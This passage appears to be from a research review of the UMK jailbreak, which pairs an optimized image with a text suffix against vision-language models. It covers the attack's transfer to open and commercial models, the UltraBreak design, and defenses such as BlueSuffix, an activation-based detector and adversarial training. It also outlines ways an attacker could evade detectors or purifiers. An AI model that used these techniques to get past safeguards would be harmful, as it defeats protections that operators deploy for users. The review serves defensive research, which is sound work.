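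Wang and colleagues published only totals, which show that the UMK failed on 4 requests and GCG-V on 17. If GCG-V also failed on all 4 of the requests that the UMK failed on, then the UMK succeeded on 13 requests where GCG-V failed, and GCG-V never succeeded where the UMK failed. If the failures didn't overlap at all, those counts are 17 and 4. Even then, if the two attacks were equally effective, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred, so the UMK's advantage over GCG-V on these requests is solid.

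The test does not clearly establish what each part contributes. Without the toxic stage, the attack failed on 8 requests. At best, the full UMK succeeded on 4 requests where this version failed, and the reverse never happened. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight. Without the suffix, the attack failed on 11 requests, and chance would produce a result that one-sided between about 2% and 12% of the time, depending on how the failures overlap. The suffix may well contribute more than the toxic stage, as the averages of 8 and 5 points suggest, but 100 requests are too few to be sure.

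These calculations account only for chance in which requests were drawn. The optimization also involves chance at many points, so running it again would produce a different key, which might work better or worse. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs for any of the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the measurement three times for the toxicity test, and the results for their unconstrained image varied by about one point, but they used the same image each time. How much success rates on MiniGPT-4 vary between keys is unknown, though *JailBound* (2025) recorded a rate of only 66.67% for the UMK on a different set of requests, about physical harm.

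## Transfer to other models and defenses

The UMK is a bigger threat if the same key also works on other models and gets past ordinary safeguards. Wang and colleagues concede that the key transfers poorly but give no figures, and they tested it only against MiniGPT-4's own safety training. Other researchers have since tested the key on newer models and, in one case, against a defense.

### The key on newer open models

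Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, made a new UMK on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B. They kept the original two stages and iteration counts but took the harmful requests from SafeBench, a set of 500 requests. They then tested the key with new requests on the same model and five other open models, using an automatic classifier to judge the responses.

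| Model | SafeBench, no attack | SafeBench, UMK | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, UMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 18.41% | 97.78% | 0.38% | 70.00% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86% | 0.63% | 1.92% | 0.38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.29% | 15.24% | 0.00% | 2.69% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.32% | 20.63% | 21.35% | 16.35% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.37% | 12.70% | 4.42% | 2.12% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.03% | 50.79% | 2.12% | 4.42% |
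| Average without the surrogate | 40.57% | 20.00% | 5.96% | 5.19% |

Cui and colleagues were promoting their own attack, UltraBreak, so they had a reason to want competing attacks to do badly. But one of them, Xingjun Ma, also worked on the UMK, and the key they produced worked very well on its surrogate, the model used to optimize it. A faulty reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the key's failures on other models.

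The surrogate's results are in one respect better evidence for the UMK than the original 96%, because the surrogate, Qwen2-VL, complied with only 2 of 520 AdvBench requests without any attack, whereas MiniGPT-4 complied with 37%. With the key, Qwen2-VL complied with 364, even though no AdvBench requests were used to optimize the key. The image from the first stage, tested alone as VAJM, succeeded on less than 1% of requests in either set. The joint stage therefore produced nearly all of the effect on this model, though the first-stage image may still have been a useful starting point.

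On most of the other models, requests succeeded more often without the key. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 80% of SafeBench requests without the key and 21% with it. The noisy image and meaningless suffix may lead a model to give vague or irrelevant answers, which the classifier doesn't count as successes. The key transferred slightly to Qwen2.5-VL, the surrogate's successor, raising the number of harmful answers on AdvBench from 0 to 14. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, but too small to be of much use to an attacker. On MM-SafetyBench, a third set of requests, the key also lowered the average success rate across the five models, from 35.10% to 21.82%.

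### Commercial models

Cui and colleagues tested three small commercial models on a milder selection of requests. The key lowered the success rate from 28% to 6% on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and from 6% to 0% on Claude 3 Haiku, but raised it from 26.00% to 37.78% on GPT-4.1-nano.

That rise is weak evidence of transfer. The two percentages are consistent with 13 of 50 answers and 17 of 45, so a few answers seem to be missing from the second count. With samples this small, chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in five.

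Cui and colleagues also tried two larger models from 2025. GPT-5 complied with 24% of requests both with and without the UMK. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 30% without it and 16% with it. UltraBreak, which they designed to transfer, reached only 26% on GPT-5 and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute this to the size of their surrogate, since in their tests on open models the attack generally transferred better from larger surrogates and worse to larger targets. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results are only indirect evidence about the newest ones.

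### How similar two models must be

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) studied optimized images without a text suffix on more than 40 open VLMs. Many of these models differed in only one or two features, which let the researchers examine the effect of each. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimized on within 500 steps, but it didn't transfer to models that shared only a vision encoder or a language model with that one. An image optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

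Jailbreak images transferred partially only between models that were nearly identical. Four models started from the same weights and were trained on overlapping data. An image optimized on the first model raised the other three models' scores for how harmful and useful their answers were from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model scored about 87.5%.

Even further training of the same model weakened the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image on a model after one pass through its training data. After the third pass, the image's score had dropped to about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% the model scored without an attack. The attack did not transfer at all between two models that started out identical when one of them had an extra first stage that trained the connector between its vision encoder and language model.

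These near-copies had the same architecture and tokenizer, so a difference in parameters alone is evidently enough to weaken or prevent an image's transfer.

This also makes a key built on public weights less of a threat to a company's online service. If the company has trained the model further, the key may stop working even though nobody tried to block it. An attacker with several close relatives of the company's model would have a better chance. Schaeffer and colleagues found that images optimized on eight such relatives transferred strongly to most of the targets they tried.

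### Why exact targets overfit

Cui and colleagues trace part of the transfer problem to the loss. The UMK rewards one exact sequence of tokens, although many other openings would work equally well for the attacker. Suppose an image already makes the surrogate begin with "Sure" half the time and with "Certainly" another 45% of the time. The surrogate agrees in 95% of cases, but the loss counts only "Sure" and is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If it counted both words, it would be 0.05. The search therefore keeps adjusting pixels to change which word the surrogate uses, and another model may use different words.

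UltraBreak instead rewards outputs close in meaning to the target and restricts the image so the search can't rely on fragile pixel patterns. Cui and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured average success on AdvBench across four models other than the surrogate.

| Version of UltraBreak | Average success on four other models |
|---|---|
| Complete | 57.64% |
| Exact-token target | 40.15% |
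| No restrictions on the image | 29.86% |
| Text only, no image | 25.48% |

Removing the restrictions on the image lowered the success rate more than returning to exact tokens did, so the UMK's target is probably not its main handicap. Some of UltraBreak's success also does not depend on the image. UltraBreak adds a fixed instruction to the user's request, and with that text alone LLaVA-1.6 complied 91% of the time (last row).

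Schaeffer and colleagues offer an explanation consistent with the importance of restricting the image. Their images could take about 10^2,000,000 different values, compared with roughly 10^100 for a GCG suffix, so a search can find an image that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight at once, without relying on anything models have in common. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one. The explanation remains a conjecture, but it would also apply to the UMK's image, which can take any valid colour values.

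### A joint attack that transfers better

Attacks that optimize an image and a suffix together don't always transfer so poorly. *Align is not Enough* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the UMK's, describes a joint attack that alternates between improving the image with the suffix held fixed and improving the suffix with the image held fixed. It steadies each update with gradients from nearby points, to avoid solutions that work only at one precise setting. The UMK has no such safeguard against overfitting. The newer attack has no toxic stage, and its suffix is 10 tokens long, compared with the UMK's 20.

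Wang, Hu and colleagues optimized keys on two small models and tried each on ten others. With GPT-4 as judge, the joint attack beat both GCG and VAJM in all 20 pairings, and its success rate was 2 to 32 percentage points higher than the better of the two. A key optimized on LLaVA-7B, for example, succeeded on 46% of requests to LLaVA-13B, compared with 24% for VAJM and 10% for GCG. On GPT-4o, however, the joint attack succeeded on at most 4% of requests.

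These rates are hard to compare with those of Cui and colleagues. The transfer tables include no rate without an attack, and some open models comply with many harmful requests even without one. Several targets are also closely related to the surrogates. The UMK was not among the attacks tested, so it is unclear how much of the better transfer comes from the method and how much from easier targets.

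The study compares the jointly optimized key with a VAJM image and a GCG suffix that were optimized separately and then paired, a comparison the UMK paper lacks. The pair did worse, which supports the idea that the two inputs should adapt to each other, although the methods also differ in other ways. Steadying the gradients seems to explain little of the difference, since removing it from either input lowered the score by at most 6 points on the three models tested.

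### Cleaning the image and rewriting the text

A service operator can also change a user's input before the model receives it. *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which Xingjun Ma also co-authored, combines three such changes.

1. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step, which should also remove patterns that an attacker has tuned to particular pixels.
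2. A language model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3, rewrites the text in more detail while keeping its meaning.
3. A small language model, GPT-2, adds a protective suffix that helps the target model recognize a harmful request.

Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator π by reinforcement learning. A judge gives the target model's answer y a reward R(y) of 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. The training maximizes

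E[ R(y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over suffixes that the generator produces. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved from the original GPT-2, π₀. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away, and this penalty keeps the generator from producing only a few repetitive suffixes.

The BlueSuffix paper didn't test its defense against the UMK. The closest substitute is BAP, a June 2024 attack that combines a universal image with text rewritten for each purpose. The results on MiniGPT-4 were as follows:

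| Attack | No defense | Image purification | Safety prompt | Both | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAJM (image) | 47.50% | 40.00% | 27.50% | 20.00% | 0.00% |
| GCG (text) | 46.00% | 44.00% | 16.00% | 15.00% | 0.00% |
| BAP (image and text) | 62.26% | 22.83% | 21.42% | 16.07% | 9.37% |

Image purification did almost nothing against GCG, because GCG's attack is in the text. It also did little against VAJM, which the UMK's image stage is based on. Rewriting the text may be the more promising defense against the UMK, because the UMK's suffix is close to gibberish and depends on its exact tokens. BAP's text is ordinary language with a harmful purpose, which survives a faithful rewrite. But Zhao and colleagues found that rewriting without the protective suffix sometimes made a jailbreak stronger.

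They also tested an attacker who knows the defense and reruns BAP on inputs that BlueSuffix has already cleaned. BlueSuffix then cleaned the results again, and the success rate on LLaVA rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%. A more demanding test would use gradients through the image purifier to search for an image that still jailbreaks the model after cleaning.

In their test, adding BlueSuffix modestly reduced the share of 500 harmless prompts that LLaVA answered properly, from 81.60% to 78.00%. BlueSuffix also passes every message through three extra models.

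Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) got weaker results from BlueSuffix when they compared it with their own defense in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. Jailbreaks that wrap a request in a prepared text template still succeeded 65% of the time on LLaVA, down from 69%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 54.5% to 49.1%. They did the rewriting with Llama 3, which Zhao and colleagues had found about as effective as GPT-4o.

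### Detecting the key

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, did test a defense on the UMK itself. Their detector looks for signs of danger inside the model. At each layer l, a simple classifier turns the model's internal activations e into an estimate of how unsafe the model considers the input:

cₗ = σ( wₗ · eₗ + bₗ )

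The weights w and the constant b come from training on safe and harmful requests without jailbreaks. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the pattern of estimates that safe inputs produce across the layers. If it reconstructs a new input's pattern badly, the detector flags the input. The detector needs no examples of attacks, because an attack that changes the model's answer usually still leaves traces of a harmful request in the middle layers.

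Liang and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a random attacked input gets a higher danger score than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Against the UMK, their detector scored 1.0000 on all three models tested (LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM). Five earlier detectors scored between 0.06 and 0.97, and the same detector could do well on one model and badly on another. GradSafe scored 0.97 on Qwen2.5-VL but 0.06 on LLaVA, where it nearly always rated attacked inputs safer than safe ones.

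The detector's perfect test scores may not hold in use. Its safe training examples were questions about pictures, and its harmful ones came from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests used to optimize the UMK. Real users' messages are more varied, so false alarms could be more common. The tested attack also wasn't optimized to evade the detector. An attacker with the model's weights could add the detector's score to the loss and look for a key that both jailbreaks the model and evades detection.

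### Training on images and suffixes together

A user who has a model's weights can run it without input filters or detectors, so these defenses protect a model only when someone else runs it. Adversarial training teaches the model itself to refuse attacked inputs, though fine-tuning might undo this.

Training against text attacks alone seems insufficient. Zhao and colleagues tested two such training methods on MiniGPT-4. The methods reduced GCG's success rate from 46% to 8% and 15%, but BAP's only from 62.26% to 34.94% and 40.89%.

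ProEAT, a defense by Lu and colleagues, generates adversarial images with PGD and adversarial text suffixes with GCG, then uses them to train the language model and the layer that connects it to the vision encoder. One part of the loss rewards refusing the attacked requests, and another preserves normal answers to harmless ones. The balance between the two parts adjusts automatically during training. On LLaVA, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 45.2% to 5.4%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose slightly on LLaVA but fell by 3.5 points on mPLUG-Owl2.

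ProEAT trains on the same two kinds of input that make up the UMK, but those five attacks did not include the UMK or any other jointly optimized pair. Three used text jailbreaks, and two used images that display or illustrate the harmful request. The training attacks were also much weaker than the UMK. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a 255-point scale, while the UMK can change the image without limit. They ran GCG for 20 iterations, while the UMK updates its suffix 200 times. The full attack may still jailbreak a model that resists the weaker versions.

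Testing the UMK on other models and defenses should now take less work. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolbox that includes the UMK among its 13 attacks, along with 15 defenses. The toolbox scores an answer's harmfulness, relevance to the request and level of detail separately, so a harmful but off-topic answer no longer has to be counted as simply a success or a failure.
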